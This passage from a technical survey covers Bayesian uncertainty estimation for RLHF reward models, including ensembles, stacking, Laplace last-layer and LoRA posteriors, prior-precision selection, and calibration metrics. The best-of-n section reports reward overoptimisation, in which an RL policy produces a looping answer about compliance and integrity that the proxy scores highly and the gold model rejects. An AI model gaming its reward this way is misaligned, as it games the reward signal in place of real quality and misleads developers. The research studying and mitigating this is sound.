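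Pearce and colleagues also counted how often classifiers gave a confidence of at least 90 percent on unfamiliar inputs. Five anchored networks trained on film reviews did this 0.9 percent of the time on one kind of random text, compared with 5.5 percent for networks with ordinary weight decay. For clothing-image classifiers, anchoring helped a lot on pure noise but not on the "edge" test category, where the figures were 45 and 43 percent. Low confidence on random noise is therefore weak evidence of low confidence on the less extreme inputs that an optimiser might choose.

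Like any ensemble with fixed hyperparameters, an anchored one averages over weights only.

### Ensembles as empirical Bayes

Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, argue that even an ordinary ensemble performs exact Bayesian inference. They treat the entire prior over the weights as a hyperparameter and set it by ML-II:

1. For any prior, the marginal likelihood is the average of p(D | w) over weights drawn from that prior.
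2. An average cannot exceed the maximum. If the prior can take any form, the best choice puts all its probability on weight vectors that reach the maximum likelihood.
3. These weight vectors all have the same likelihood, so Bayes' rule multiplies their prior probabilities by the same constant. The posterior is identical to the prior.
4. Suppose M networks have each reached the maximum likelihood. A prior with a point mass of 1/M on each network is one of the best priors and is also its own posterior. Averaging over it gives the ensemble's prediction.

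For example, suppose only three weight vectors are possible, with likelihoods of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.05. An even prior gives a marginal likelihood of 0.15 and posterior probabilities of 0.44, 0.44 and 0.11. Moving all the prior probability to the first two vectors raises the marginal likelihood to 0.2. With an equal split between them, each has a posterior probability of 0.5.

On this interpretation, the usual ensemble is an extreme form of ML-II. It averages over weights, but under a single prior chosen after seeing the data. The marginal likelihood equals the maximum likelihood, so it no longer penalizes complexity. ML-II can overfit badly even with deep kernels, which give it far less freedom to choose the prior.

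The argument is correct under its assumptions but explains little about calibration. In the example, the marginal likelihood is the same whether the prior is split evenly between the two best weight vectors, split 0.99 to 0.01, or placed entirely on one of them. Training a single network to maximum likelihood is therefore also exact Bayesian inference in this sense, even though the result has no epistemic uncertainty. Since the argument applies equally to one network and to 20, it can't explain why 20 are better calibrated. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many priors are equally good, that their result does not identify which one gives the best uncertainty estimates, and that such priors arguably "trivialize Bayesian inference".

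The equal weights also depend on perfect optimisation. Suppose two networks differ by 0.001 in mean log loss over 50,000 training examples. The total difference is 50, so if the prior gives them equal mass, the posterior odds are e^50 to 1 and the worse network has practically no posterior weight. An ordinary ensemble of the two still gives it half the weight. Weight decay and early stopping make differences of this size likely.

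Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues also summarise other accounts of ensembles. Wilson and Izmailov treat the trained networks as rough samples from a posterior with a fixed prior. Wild and colleagues conclude that, for a fixed prior, an ensemble is not Bayesian unless its members train jointly with a term that encourages diversity. Abe and colleagues report that a single larger network with the same accuracy as an ensemble has equally good uncertainty estimates. If that holds generally, ensembles are better calibrated mainly because they are more accurate.

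### Varying the hyperparameters as well as the seed

In *Hyperparameter Ensembles for Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification*, Wenzel, Snoek and colleagues (2020) built ensembles whose members differ in both seed and hyperparameters. Their "hyper-deep ensemble" of K networks takes four steps:

1. Train many networks with randomly chosen hyperparameters.
2. Build an ensemble one network at a time, always adding the network that most improves the ensemble's score on validation data. The same network can be added more than once, which gives it more weight.
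3. Retrain each selected hyperparameter setting from K different seeds.
4. Repeat the greedy selection on the retrained networks.

The larger experiments started from 100 random settings of a label-smoothing parameter and six weight-decay strengths. The seed-only ensembles used the best single setting from the same search. The results below are for ensembles of four ResNet-20 image classifiers. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

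| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | NLPD | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Single network | 0.682 | 1.178 | 0.064 |
| CIFAR-100 | Seeds only | 0.726 | 0.971 | 0.059 |
| CIFAR-100 | Seeds and hyperparameters | 0.742 | 0.925 | 0.049 |
| CIFAR-10 | Single network | 0.927 | 0.262 | 0.035 |
| CIFAR-10 | Seeds only | 0.937 | 0.193 | 0.010 |
| CIFAR-10 | Seeds and hyperparameters | 0.940 | 0.192 | 0.012 |

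Varying the hyperparameters helped on CIFAR-100, but much less than going from one network to four. On CIFAR-10 it made almost no difference. With a larger network on CIFAR-100, varying the hyperparameters lowered the NLPD only from 0.661 to 0.652. Large hyper-deep ensembles were also slightly worse calibrated than seed-only ones.

Wenzel and colleagues also ran significance tests on smaller networks. With three-member ensembles, likelihood and accuracy improved significantly (p-values of about 0.00001 and 0.00002), but ECE did not change significantly (p = 0.25). Retraining from new seeds may not be essential, since selecting members directly from 70 networks from the hyperparameter search worked almost as well.

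Hyper-deep ensembles were more confident than seed-only ensembles in three of four tests on unfamiliar images. For example, when trained on CIFAR-100 and shown photographs of house numbers, they had a mean confidence of 0.58, against 0.54 for seed-only ensembles. *NOMU* (Heiss, Weissteiner and colleagues, 2022) studied regression with few data points and little noise, and reports that both kinds of ensemble sometimes gave bounds that were unreasonably narrow far from the data or unreasonably wide at the training points.

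*On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (Fredsgaard and Schmidt, 2025) gives all members the same weight decay and compares choosing it for the average single network with choosing it for the ensemble as a whole. The two choices can differ because the members' errors partly cancel when their predictions are averaged. If two networks predict 1 and 3 when the true value is 2, each has a squared error of 1, but their average has none. An ensemble can therefore perform well even when its members individually overfit, and on three of the four tasks it did best with less weight decay than was best for the average single network.

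| Task | Networks | Error, tuned singly | Error, tuned jointly | ECE, tuned singly | ECE, tuned jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images | 4 | 4.09% | 4.12% | 0.009 | 0.006 |
| NCI1 molecular graphs | 4 | 19.22% | 18.47% | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| Covertype tabular data | 8 | 3.31% | 3.16% | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| AG News text | 8 | 7.55% | 7.55% | 0.020 | 0.020 |

Joint tuning improved calibration on one task, worsened it on another and left it unchanged on two. The effects were small, and the experiment still used a single hyperparameter value throughout, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the results for hyper-deep ensembles.

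Fredsgaard and Schmidt also found that calibrating each network separately can make an ensemble's calibration worse, as it did on CIFAR-10. Averaging probabilities usually makes them less extreme, so an average of well-calibrated networks can be underconfident. They therefore recommend calibrating the networks jointly.

### Why selection by validation score is not Bayesian model averaging

Greedy selection can give weights such as 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, which look like posterior probabilities but mean something different. Bayesian model averaging weights each model by its own marginal likelihood and prior probability. Greedy selection instead looks for a combination that predicts the validation data well, so a network's weight depends on what the other networks already get right. The method is close to stacking, which Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive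 distributions*, extended from point predictions to full predictive distributions. Stacking chooses the weights that maximise

Σ_i log Σ_k w_k p(y_i | D_(−i), M_k), with w_k ≥ 0 and Σ_k w_k = 1

where M_k is model k and D_(−i) is the data without example i.

Suppose two models each predict every example from the earlier ones, and model A's log likelihood is higher than model B's by an average of 0.01 per example. A then gives each observed outcome only about 1 percent more probability than B does, on average. Over 10,000 examples, the difference in log likelihood adds up to 100. If the two models start with equal prior probability, the posterior odds in favor of A are e^100, or about 3 × 10^43 to 1, so Bayesian model averaging gives B almost no weight.

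Stacking may still keep B if the two models make different mistakes. Suppose the examples come in two equally common kinds and the leave-one-out predictions are the same as the sequential ones. The middle columns show the probability given to the observed outcome.

| | First kind | Second kind | Mean log likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.60 | −0.308 |
| Model B | 0.60 | 0.88 | −0.318 |
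| Stacking (56% A, 44% B) | 0.77 | 0.72 | −0.293 |

The stacked mixture beats A by about 0.015 per example, or 147 in total. If B instead gave 1 percent less probability than A on every example, stacking would drop B too.

Bayesian model averaging correctly settles on the model that generated the data if that model is among the candidates, but if it isn't, the averaging eventually settles on the least wrong candidate, as Yao and colleagues note. Waxman, Llorente and Djurić (2025) show in *Bayesian Ensembling* that with K models that start out equally probable, the total log loss of Bayesian model averaging exceeds that of the best single model by at most log K, which is 0.69 for two models. Averaging therefore does almost as well as the best single model, but it can do much worse than the best mixture.

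Posterior weights also depend heavily on each model's prior. Yao and colleagues give the example of a parameter that has a Gaussian prior with a standard deviation of 10 and whose estimate probably lies between −1 and 1. Raising the standard deviation to 100 hardly changes the model's predictions but divides its posterior probability by roughly ten.

Stacking has a partial Bayesian justification. Le and Clarke (2016), in *A Bayes interpretation of stacking for M-complete and M-open settings*, show that with enough data it approaches the optimal Bayesian decision if a true model exists outside the list of candidates. The result does not cover cases where nobody can specify the true model, which seems the more realistic description of human preferences. Waxman and colleagues add that the stacking weights are hyperparameters, chosen to maximise the mixture's marginal likelihood. Stacking is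 therefore also a form of ML-II, and using it to combine networks with different weight decays does not marginalise over weight decay.

Waxman and colleagues tested both methods on five Bayesian neural networks that differed only in their initial parameters. They trained the networks on images of handwritten digits and updated the mixture weights as the data arrived. Bayesian model averaging collapsed to one network, while stacking kept a more balanced mixture and predicted better. An ordinary deep ensemble avoids this collapse because it weights its networks equally regardless of the data.

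But spreading the weights more evenly does not always improve predictions. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (Bhide, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write candidate statistical models for predicting US counties' losses from natural hazards. Bayesian model averaging gave at least 99.8 percent of the weight to one candidate on all three tasks, even though each task had only 20 training points. Stacking spread the weight over two or three candidates, but the held-out scores were almost identical. On wildfires, for example, the score was −177.90 with stacking and −177.92 without it. With ten test counties per task, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

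Stacking weights also depend on the mix of inputs used to choose them. In the two-model example, suppose a policy trained against the mixture produced only examples of the second kind. The best weights would then be 0 for A and 1 for B, but the mixture would still give A a weight of 0.56 and assign the observed outcomes a probability of 0.72 instead of 0.88. Only new labels on the policy's outputs would reveal the problem.

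## Reward models with a Bayesian last layer or adapter

An ensemble requires a separate training run for each member. An approach that uses less compute trains one reward model and approximates the posterior over a small part of its weights, either the last layer or small added matrices called adapters. This posterior has an explicit prior precision, which one can fix by ML-II or average over, as with a Gaussian process.

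### A posterior for the last layer

Write z for the embedding of a prompt and an answer (the final hidden state) and θ for the weights of the reward model's linear layer, so r = θᵀz. Suppose we freeze the network that produces z and give θ a Gaussian prior with mean zero and precision λ. Each weight then has a prior variance of 1/λ, and fitting θ becomes logistic regression on differences between embeddings. For comparison i, let

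d_i = z_i⁺ − z_i⁻ and p_i = σ(θᵀd_i)

so that p_i is the probability the model gives to the labeller's actual choice. Up to a constant, the negative log posterior is

J(θ) = −Σ log p_i + (λ/2) ‖θ‖²

Setting its gradient to zero gives a condition for the mode θ̂:

λθ̂ = Σ (1 − p_i) d_i

Each comparison pulls the weights towards its own embedding difference, and the pull is stronger when the model gives the labeller's choice a low probability. The prior pulls the weights back towards zero. Since p_i depends on θ̂, the equation has no closed-form solution, but J is convex and gradient descent finds its single minimum. Differentiating again gives the Hessian:

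H = Σ p_i (1 − p_i) d_i d_iᵀ + λI

The Laplace approximation is a Gaussian with mean θ̂ and covariance H⁻¹. The variance of an answer's reward is therefore zᵀH⁻¹z, and the variance of the difference between two answers' rewards is (z − z′)ᵀH⁻¹(z − z′).

The factor p(1 − p) is largest at a probability of 0.5, where it is 0.25, and falls to about 0.01 at 0.99. Suppose λ = 1 and there are 400 comparisons whose embeddings differ by one unit along the same direction. If the model gives each choice a probability of 0.5, the variance along that direction is 1/(100 + 1), or about 0.01. At a probability of 0.99, it is about 0.20. When a head fits its training pairs with near certainty, those pairs add very little curvature, so the variance moves back towards the prior value of 1/λ and depends heavily on λ.

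*RewardUQ* leaves out these factors, following earlier work by Das and colleagues on active learning, in which the model's uncertainty determines which pairs to label next. With the factors included, the exact Hessian must be summed again over the whole dataset after every update to θ̂, because each update changes all of them. Without them, each new comparison adds one term to the existing sum. But since no factor exceeds 1/4, leaving them out makes H larger and the estimated variance smaller. In the example, the variance becomes 1/401, or 0.0025, whatever the probabilities are. That is a quarter of the Laplace value at a probability of 0.5 and about an eightieth of it at 0.99. In directions with no data, the variance is still 1/λ, so multiplying all the variances by one constant would not correct the error.

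The printed formulas in *RewardUQ* also use λ in two different ways. The loss for the mode averages over the n comparisons, while the Hessian sums over them. Multiplying the loss by n turns its average into a sum and λ into nλ, so the mode corresponds to a prior precision of nλ, while the Hessian uses λ. If the software follows these formulas, then with about 62,000 training pairs and λ = 0.01, the prior precision would be 620 for the fitted weights and 0.01 for their error bars.

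The variance of a single score can also be misleading, much as an arbitrary constant can inflate an ensemble's spread. Any part of the embedding that depends only on the prompt cancels out of d_i, so the weights on that part keep their prior variance. This can greatly increase the variance of every answer's score without affecting the difference between two answers' scores.

### From the last layer to adapters

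A last-layer posterior treats the embeddings as known, although fine-tuning usually changes them. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a common way to fine-tune a large model without changing its original weights. It adds the product BA of two thin matrices to a weight matrix W₀. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix W₀ has about 16.8 million entries, while a rank-8 adapter for it has 65,536.

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, put an approximate posterior on A and B. Their method, Laplace-LoRA, has four steps:

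1. Fine-tune the adapters as usual, and centre the Gaussian on the result.
2. Approximate the curvature. LLaMA2-7B has about 6 million adapter weights, so a full Hessian would have 36 trillion entries. Laplace-LoRA uses a separate block for each layer and approximates each block by a Kronecker product of two smaller matrices, one built from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its outputs.
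3. Linearise the network around the fine-tuned weights, so that a small change in the weights changes the output by gᵀ(θ − θ̂), where g is the gradient of the output.
4. Compute the output variance gᵀΣg, where Σ is the inverse of the approximate Hessian, including λI.

The last step uses the last-layer formula with the gradient g in place of the embedding z. Laplace-LoRA adds roughly 1 to 5 percent to the memory needed for fine-tuning and, if run once at the end, about 1 percent to the time. A simpler version that ignored correlations between weights, keeping only the diagonal of the curvature, did not consistently improve calibration.

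Step 1 usually includes no penalty matching the prior, so *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026), a benchmark of Bayesian LoRA methods, describes the centre as the maximum-likelihood fit, not the posterior mode. Changing λ afterwards therefore changes the error bars but not the fitted output. Two newer methods, *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) and *BaLoRA* (2026), learn a distribution over adapter weights during training instead of fitting one afterwards.

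### Choosing the prior precision

One way to choose λ is to compare several values on validation data. *RewardUQ* tried 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 for its Bayesian linear head, and each was best for at least one base model. In directions with no data, the smallest and largest values give variances that differ by a factor of 100. Even if the best λ lies between 0.001 and 0.1, the nearest value tried can be off by a factor of about 3.

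ML-II needs no validation data. The Laplace approximation to the log marginal likelihood for k weights is, up to a constant,

log p(D | λ) ≈ log p(D | θ̂) − (λ/2) ‖θ̂‖² + (k/2) log λ − ½ log |H|

Setting the derivative with respect to log λ to zero gives

λ‖θ̂‖² = γ, with γ = Σ e_j / (e_j + λ)

where the e_j are the eigenvalues of H before adding λI. Each term in γ is close to 1 if the data determine that direction and close to 0 if the prior does, so γ counts the well-determined weights. The estimated prior variance 1/λ is the sum of the squared fitted weights divided by γ, not by k. MacKay (1992), in *Bayesian Interpolation*, derives this condition for linear models. In practice, one can alternate between computing γ and setting λ to γ/‖θ̂‖². *Distributed Lag Neural Additive Models* (2026) uses the same condition for a Laplace last layer, but calls it an approximation because the method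 does not refit the weights for each λ.

In the 2023 Laplace-LoRA experiments, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B to answer common-sense questions and chose λ both by ML-II and by validation. For ML-II, they trained on all the training data and evaluated the model after 5,000 steps. For validation, they trained on 80 percent of the data, chose λ by log loss on the rest, and used the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy. The figures below are expected calibration errors in percentage points.

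| Task | ML-II: no posterior | Last layer | All adapters | Validation: no posterior | Last layer | All adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande small | 31.2 | 22.8 | 2.1 | 30.8 | 11.6 | 7.8 |
| WinoGrande medium | 23.0 | 22.6 | 7.4 | 24.9 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| ARC-Easy | 13.4 | 11.6 | 5.4 | 8.9 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 16.1 | 15.8 | 6.4 | 9.8 | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| BoolQ | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.1 | 7.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 |

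The last-layer posterior barely helped on four of the five tasks when λ was set by ML-II. When λ was set by validation instead, it did nearly as well as the posterior over all the adapters, and slightly better on two tasks. The last layer was evidently flexible enough to correct much of the overconfidence, but the λ from ML-II left most of it uncorrected. This may be because fine-tuning had already fitted the rest of the network to the same training answers, so the training likelihood barely reflected the overconfidence. The comparison is only approximate because the two halves of the table use different checkpoints and amounts of training data.

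Much of the benefit in the validation experiments may also come from tuning on held-out data. Temperature scaling, which divides the model's outputs by one constant chosen on validation data, reduced the error to 4.7 on ARC-Easy and 6.3 on WinoGrande medium without using a posterior.

Calibration was much worse on unfamiliar questions. When Yang and colleagues tested the OpenBookQA model on computer science, engineering, law and health questions, its calibration errors were between 15.8 and 25.5 with a posterior over all the adapters and λ set by ML-II, and between 34.2 and 38.4 without a posterior. Even with the posterior, the model was badly calibrated, although no optimiser had selected the questions. All these tests involve questions with known answers, so they are only indirect evidence about reward models.

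### What averaging over λ would add

The remaining option is to put a prior on λ itself (a hyperprior) and average over its posterior. The effect depends on how precisely the data determine λ. The derivative of the approximate log marginal likelihood with respect to log λ is

½ (γ − λ‖θ̂‖²)

Differentiating again with γ and θ̂ held constant gives −½λ‖θ̂‖², which equals −γ/2 at the peak. A Gaussian with this curvature has variance 2/γ, so the posterior standard deviation of log λ is about √(2/γ), the figure MacKay gives. Holding γ constant is reasonable when the data determine almost every direction either very well or hardly at all.

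In an example from *Bayesian Interpolation*, a model with 60 basis functions has a most probable precision of 2.5, with a one-standard-deviation interval from 1.3 to 5.0. Half the width of that interval on a log scale is 0.67, so the formula gives a γ of about 4.4, which means the data determine only a few of the 60 weights well.

Consider a direction about which the data carry no information. For any λ, the weight in that direction has mean 0 and variance 1/λ. The mean does not change with λ, so all of the extra variance comes from averaging 1/λ. If log λ is Gaussian with variance 2/γ around the ML-II value λ̂, then

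E[1/λ] = (1/λ̂) exp(1/γ)

Averaging raises the variance by 22 percent and the standard deviation by about 11 percent when γ = 5, but it raises the variance by only 0.5 percent when γ = 200.

The Gaussian approximation understates the effect because the posterior for log λ has a longer tail towards small values. Suppose the data determine γ weights exactly and do not constrain the others, and the prior on log λ is flat. The posterior for λ is then a gamma distribution, and the prediction in a direction the data do not constrain is a Student t distribution with γ degrees of freedom. Its variance is γ/(γ − 2) times the ML-II value, an increase of 67 percent for γ = 5 and 1 percent for γ = 200. The 95 percent intervals widen by 31 percent and 0.6 percent, respectively. If γ is 2 or less, the variance is infinite, so a finite variance requires a more informative prior on λ.

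In well-determined directions, the variance is about 1/e_j and hardly depends on λ, so averaging makes little difference there even when γ is small.

A reward head with thousands of weights, fitted to tens of thousands of comparisons, probably has a γ in the hundreds or more. Averaging over a shared λ would then change the error bars much less than a coarse grid search could. Averaging could matter for a head fitted to 20 comparisons from one person, since γ cannot exceed the number of comparisons. It could also matter if many small groups of weights each had their own precision.

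Averaging over λ does not account for uncertainty in the frozen features, so the feature collapse that Ober described in deep kernels can also occur here at any value of λ. Laplace-LoRA accounts for uncertainty in the adapters but treats the pretrained weights as known.

### A test with best-of-n sampling

In an early application to reward models, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, tested whether Laplace-LoRA reduces overoptimisation. They used a larger "gold" reward model as a substitute for human judges. It was a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, which the developers of the AlpacaFarm dataset had trained on human preferences. The experiment ran as follows:

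1. Fine-tune a policy with 1.4 billion parameters on 10,000 AlpacaFarm instructions and responses.
2. Generate two answers to each prompt with the policy, and label the preferred one with the gold model.
3. Train a "proxy" reward model with 70 million parameters on these labels, using rank-8 adapters, and apply Laplace-LoRA.
4. Sample 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 new prompts, select answers by their proxy reward minus an uncertainty penalty, and score the selected answers with the gold model.

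They tried two penalties. If Λ is the variance of the proxy reward, the penalised reward is

r − k√Λ or r − kΛ

where k controls the strength of the penalty. For example, suppose one answer has a reward of 3 and a variance of 4, and another has a reward of 2.5 and a variance of 0.25. The unpenalised model picks the first. With k = 1, the standard-deviation penalty gives scores of 1 and 2, and the variance penalty gives −1 and 2.25, so both pick the second.

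One pool of answers is enough to estimate the results for every n up to 12,500. After sorting the pool by proxy reward, one can calculate how often each answer would rank highest among n random draws, then average the gold scores, weighted by those probabilities. With a pool of three and n = 2, the top answer ranks highest two thirds of the time and the middle one does so the rest of the time.

Without a penalty, the gold score rose and then fell as n grew, while the proxy score kept rising. Both penalties reduced this overoptimisation. The variance penalty was perhaps slightly better, especially at smaller n, and it tolerated large values of k better. An ensemble of proxies without Laplace-LoRA clearly beat the single unpenalised model, and adding Laplace-LoRA to the ensemble improved it further. The results appear only as curves, so the gains are hard to state precisely.

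A separate reinforcement-learning run shows how severe overoptimisation can become. When asked for a company that gives back to its community, the policy produced a long loop of phrases about ensuring compliance, integrity and quality. The proxy gave this response a score of 7.1, while the gold model gave it −0.9. Yang and colleagues conclude that Laplace-LoRA also helps in reinforcement learning, but their reported results for the method cover only best-of-n sampling.

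The paper doesn't report how λ was set. The proxy was trained with no weight decay, so the prior played no part in fitting the weights. In directions with no data, Λ is proportional to 1/λ, so the variance penalty depends only on the ratio k/λ. Averaging over λ with γ = 5 would raise Λ by 22 percent under the Gaussian approximation, equivalent to raising k from 1 to 1.22. The main experiments used k values of 1, 3, 5 and 10, so the choice of k probably mattered far more than the choice between ML-II and averaging would have.

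Both penalties use the variance of a single score, including any part that comes from the prompt alone. Adding the same amount to every answer's variance does not affect the ranking under the variance penalty, but it shrinks the differences between answers under the standard-deviation penalty. If two answers have variances of 1 and 4, their standard deviations differ by 1. If the prompt adds 12 to both variances, the difference falls to about 0.4. This may partly explain why the two penalties behaved differently, though the experiment did not test it.

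The ensemble version also understates uncertainty about the reward. It divides the members' average variance by the number of members, which assumes that their errors are independent, and it ignores disagreement between their scores. The errors are unlikely to be independent, since all the members are trained on labels from the same gold model. If three members give scores of 1, 2 and 3, each with a variance of 0.6, the ensemble formula gives a variance of 0.2, whereas an equal mixture of the three posteriors has a variance of about 1.27.

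Unlike the earlier tests of language models, the experiment evaluated answers that an optimiser had chosen. It measured the quality of those answers but not the proxy's calibration, which would have required comparing the proxy's predicted preference probabilities with the gold model's preferences among the selected answers. The set-up was favourable in one respect, because the gold model's preferences come from a single score and cannot form cycles, so they fit the Bradley–Terry model's assumption of one number per answer better than human preferences may. However, the proxy was 100 times smaller than the gold model and may have been unable to match it.

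### Two Bayesian reward models from 2026

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, replace the fixed embedding with random factors. Each answer has a vector of non-negative factors f, and all answers share a vector of non-negative weights Φ. The reward is

r = fᵀΦ

Duan and colleagues put gamma priors on both vectors to push most entries towards zero. They hope that a small set of active factors will separate good reasons for a preference from superficial ones such as length. Given the prompt and answer, the language model outputs the parameters of an approximate posterior for f. Φ has its own approximate posterior, and training fits both posteriors and the language model together.

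The predictions average over each answer's factors and the shared last-layer weights, but they use a single fitted value for the language model's own weights, so feature collapse remains possible.

Duan and colleagues interpret the randomness in f as ambiguity in people's preferences and the randomness in Φ as epistemic uncertainty. *RewardUQ*, by contrast, treats all uncertainty about the reward as epistemic. The distinction matters if developers penalise uncertain rewards, because a penalty on the total variance could steer a policy away from answers that people disagree about, even when the reward model has seen many similar ones.

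The training objective multiplies the penalty for departing from the prior by a constant η, which is equivalent to raising the likelihood to the power 1/η. An η below 1 therefore gives the data more weight than Bayes' rule does. SafeBayes does the opposite, lowering the weight of the data when the model is wrong. Duan and colleagues report less overoptimisation and better robustness to new kinds of data, but their method combines averaging with sparsity, so the gains can't be attributed to averaging alone.

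The model in Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, instead produces a distribution over one preference probability. Its input includes between 1 and 16 example comparisons, which show the kind of preference it should apply. For each answer, the network outputs a utility u and a confidence score s. Two answers, a and b, then give

μ = σ(u_a − u_b) and τ = softplus(s_a) + softplus(s_b) + 1

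where softplus(s) = log(1 + eˢ). The probability that people prefer a has a Beta distribution with mean μ and concentration τ, and a higher τ means a narrower distribution. The averaging is over this probability alone, with a single set of network weights. Changing the examples changes the distribution but does not update the weights.

Training balances the fit to the labels against a penalty for departing from a uniform distribution. With N training examples, the penalty has weight λ/N. Here λ is a tuning constant, not a prior precision. Hong and colleagues prove that, for a single labelled pair taken alone, the best output is a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + N/λ and 1. Bayes' rule would give the same distribution after N/λ identical votes for the chosen answer, starting from a uniform prior. With λ = 1, its mean is 0.67 when N = 1 and 0.94 when N = 16.

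The same algebra applies when labellers disagree. If a fraction q of them prefer a, the best parameters are

1 + qN/λ and 1 + (1 − q)N/λ

The concentration is always 2 + N/λ, whatever q is and however many similar pairs were in the training data. With q = 0.7 and λ = 1, the best mean is 0.57 for one example and 0.68 for 16, so it stays below 0.7 even with unlimited training data. A trained network will not reach this optimum exactly, and its τ may vary between pairs. But nothing in the training objective makes the network less confident about unfamiliar pairs, so τ is a doubtful measure of epistemic uncertainty.

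The examples do help the model adapt to different preferences. Accuracy on RM-Bench, a test for reward models, rose from 60.5 to 70.8 percent with more examples. Hong and colleagues also describe their theorem as a guarantee against overoptimisation, but they use "overoptimisation" to mean preference probabilities approaching 1 during training. A model can keep every probability below 1 and still rank a bad answer first, so the theorem does not rule out a fall in true quality when a policy optimises the reward.

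*RewardUQ*, the 2024 best-of-n experiment and the two 2026 models do not average over the hyperparameters of their priors or compare ML-II with full hyperparameter marginalisation. The estimates based on γ therefore come from theory, and these studies do not test them on a reward model.

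## Calibration of reward models measured on preference data

*RewardUQ* compares four ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty and checks them against labelled preferences. Each method gives an answer a reward r and an uncertainty u. These form an interval from r − βu to r + βu, where β is a multiplier. The methods differ in how they obtain u:

- The ensemble of small heads puts 20 two-layer networks on top of a frozen language model, and u is the standard deviation of their scores.
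- The ensemble of adapters trains eight LoRA adapters, each with its own linear head, so its members can also differ in their features.
- The dropout method uses an implicit reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The log ratio between the trained and original policies' probabilities for an answer then serves as its reward. Dropout sets random entries of the final hidden state to zero, and u is the standard deviation over 20 random patterns.
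- The Bayesian linear head takes u from the Laplace posterior for the last layer.

The ETH group trained these methods on UltraFeedback (about 62,000 pairs), a Skywork dataset (77,000) and the preference data for the Tulu 3 model (273,000). The base models were Qwen 3 general language models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and Skywork-Reward-V2 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion. The Skywork models are Qwen 3 models that had already received further training as reward models on about 26 million pairs. Adapters and dropout need more computation, so the group ran them only on models with up to 4 billion parameters.

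The hyperparameter search used only UltraFeedback. It covered 27 settings for dropout, 27 for the small heads, nine for the adapters and nine for the Bayesian head. The thresholds on validation data were 0.05 for the calibration error and 0.01 for the bound error, and a ranking score decided between the settings that met both. The final test was RewardBench, a public benchmark whose categories are chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning.

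### How the metrics work

A prediction counts as confident if the reward intervals of the two answers do not overlap, and as true if the answer with the higher reward is the one the labeller chose. This gives four rates. Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions:

| | Confident | Unconfident |
|---|---|---|
| True | 480 | 320 |
| False | 40 | 160 |

The confident true rate (CT) is 0.48, the unconfident true rate is 0.32, the confident false rate (CF) is 0.04 and the unconfident false rate is 0.16. With T as the share of true predictions and F as the share of false ones, the ranking score is

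RS = CT / (T + αF) − CF / (F + αT)

At α = 0, the score is how often the model is confident when right minus how often it is confident when wrong, regardless of its accuracy. At α = 1, it is CT − CF. The group used α = 0.2, which gives 0.48/0.84 − 0.04/0.36 = 0.46 in the example.

A high ranking score can come from accuracy alone. The model scores 0.46 with its informative intervals and would score 0.40 if every interval had zero width, which would make every prediction confident. A more accurate model, at 90 percent, would score 0.62 even with zero-width intervals.

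The expected bound calibration error (EBCE) tests the intervals against observed frequencies. The lower bound on the probability that people prefer answer a to answer b comes from the lowest plausible reward for a and the highest plausible reward for b. After sorting the lower bounds into bins, one computes

EBCE = Σ (n_k / n) max(L_k − P_k, 0)

where n_k is the number of cases in bin k, L_k is their average lower bound and P_k is the observed frequency. Upper bounds give the same result, because each pair appears in both orders.

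The error is one-sided, so a lower bound that is far too low does not increase it. Suppose a model predicts, for each of 100 pairs, a probability of 0.80 that labellers prefer the first answer, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1.39, and labellers prefer it in 70 of them. The ordinary calibration error is 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10, regardless of the interval.

| Half-width of the interval for the gap | Probability interval | EBCE | Confident? |
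|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 to 0.80 | 0.05 | Yes |
| 0.4 | 0.73 to 0.86 | 0.014 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.35 to 0.97 | 0 | No |
| 10 | 0.0002 to 1.00 | 0 | No |

The widest interval has a perfect bound error, even though it is useless. The ranking score partly compensates for this, since a model that is never confident scores zero. The bound error can also be low when intervals are too narrow. With zero-width intervals, it is exactly half the ordinary calibration error, because an overestimate in one order is an underestimate in the other. A model with a calibration error of 0.02 would therefore pass both thresholds in the search without estimating uncertainty at all.

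The bounds also tend to be too wide because they add the uncertainties of the two scores. If each score has a standard deviation of 1 and the errors are independent, the gap between the scores has a standard deviation of 1.41, but the bounds use 1 + 1 = 2. If the errors are identical, perhaps because they come entirely from the prompt, the gap is known exactly, but the bounds still use 2.

### What the comparison found

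For Qwen 3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters trained on UltraFeedback, all four methods had calibration errors below 0.1 and bound errors below 0.01 on RewardBench. The smaller model's predictions clustered around 0.5, which makes a low calibration error easier to achieve. It was slightly overconfident when it favoured one answer.

Across all configurations, calibration errors typically stayed below 0.10 and bound errors below 0.04. Both limits are looser than the thresholds used in the search, which suggests that some calibration may have been lost in moving from UltraFeedback to RewardBench. Bound error spiked sharply for the small-head ensemble on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model, which *RewardUQ* links to overfitting.

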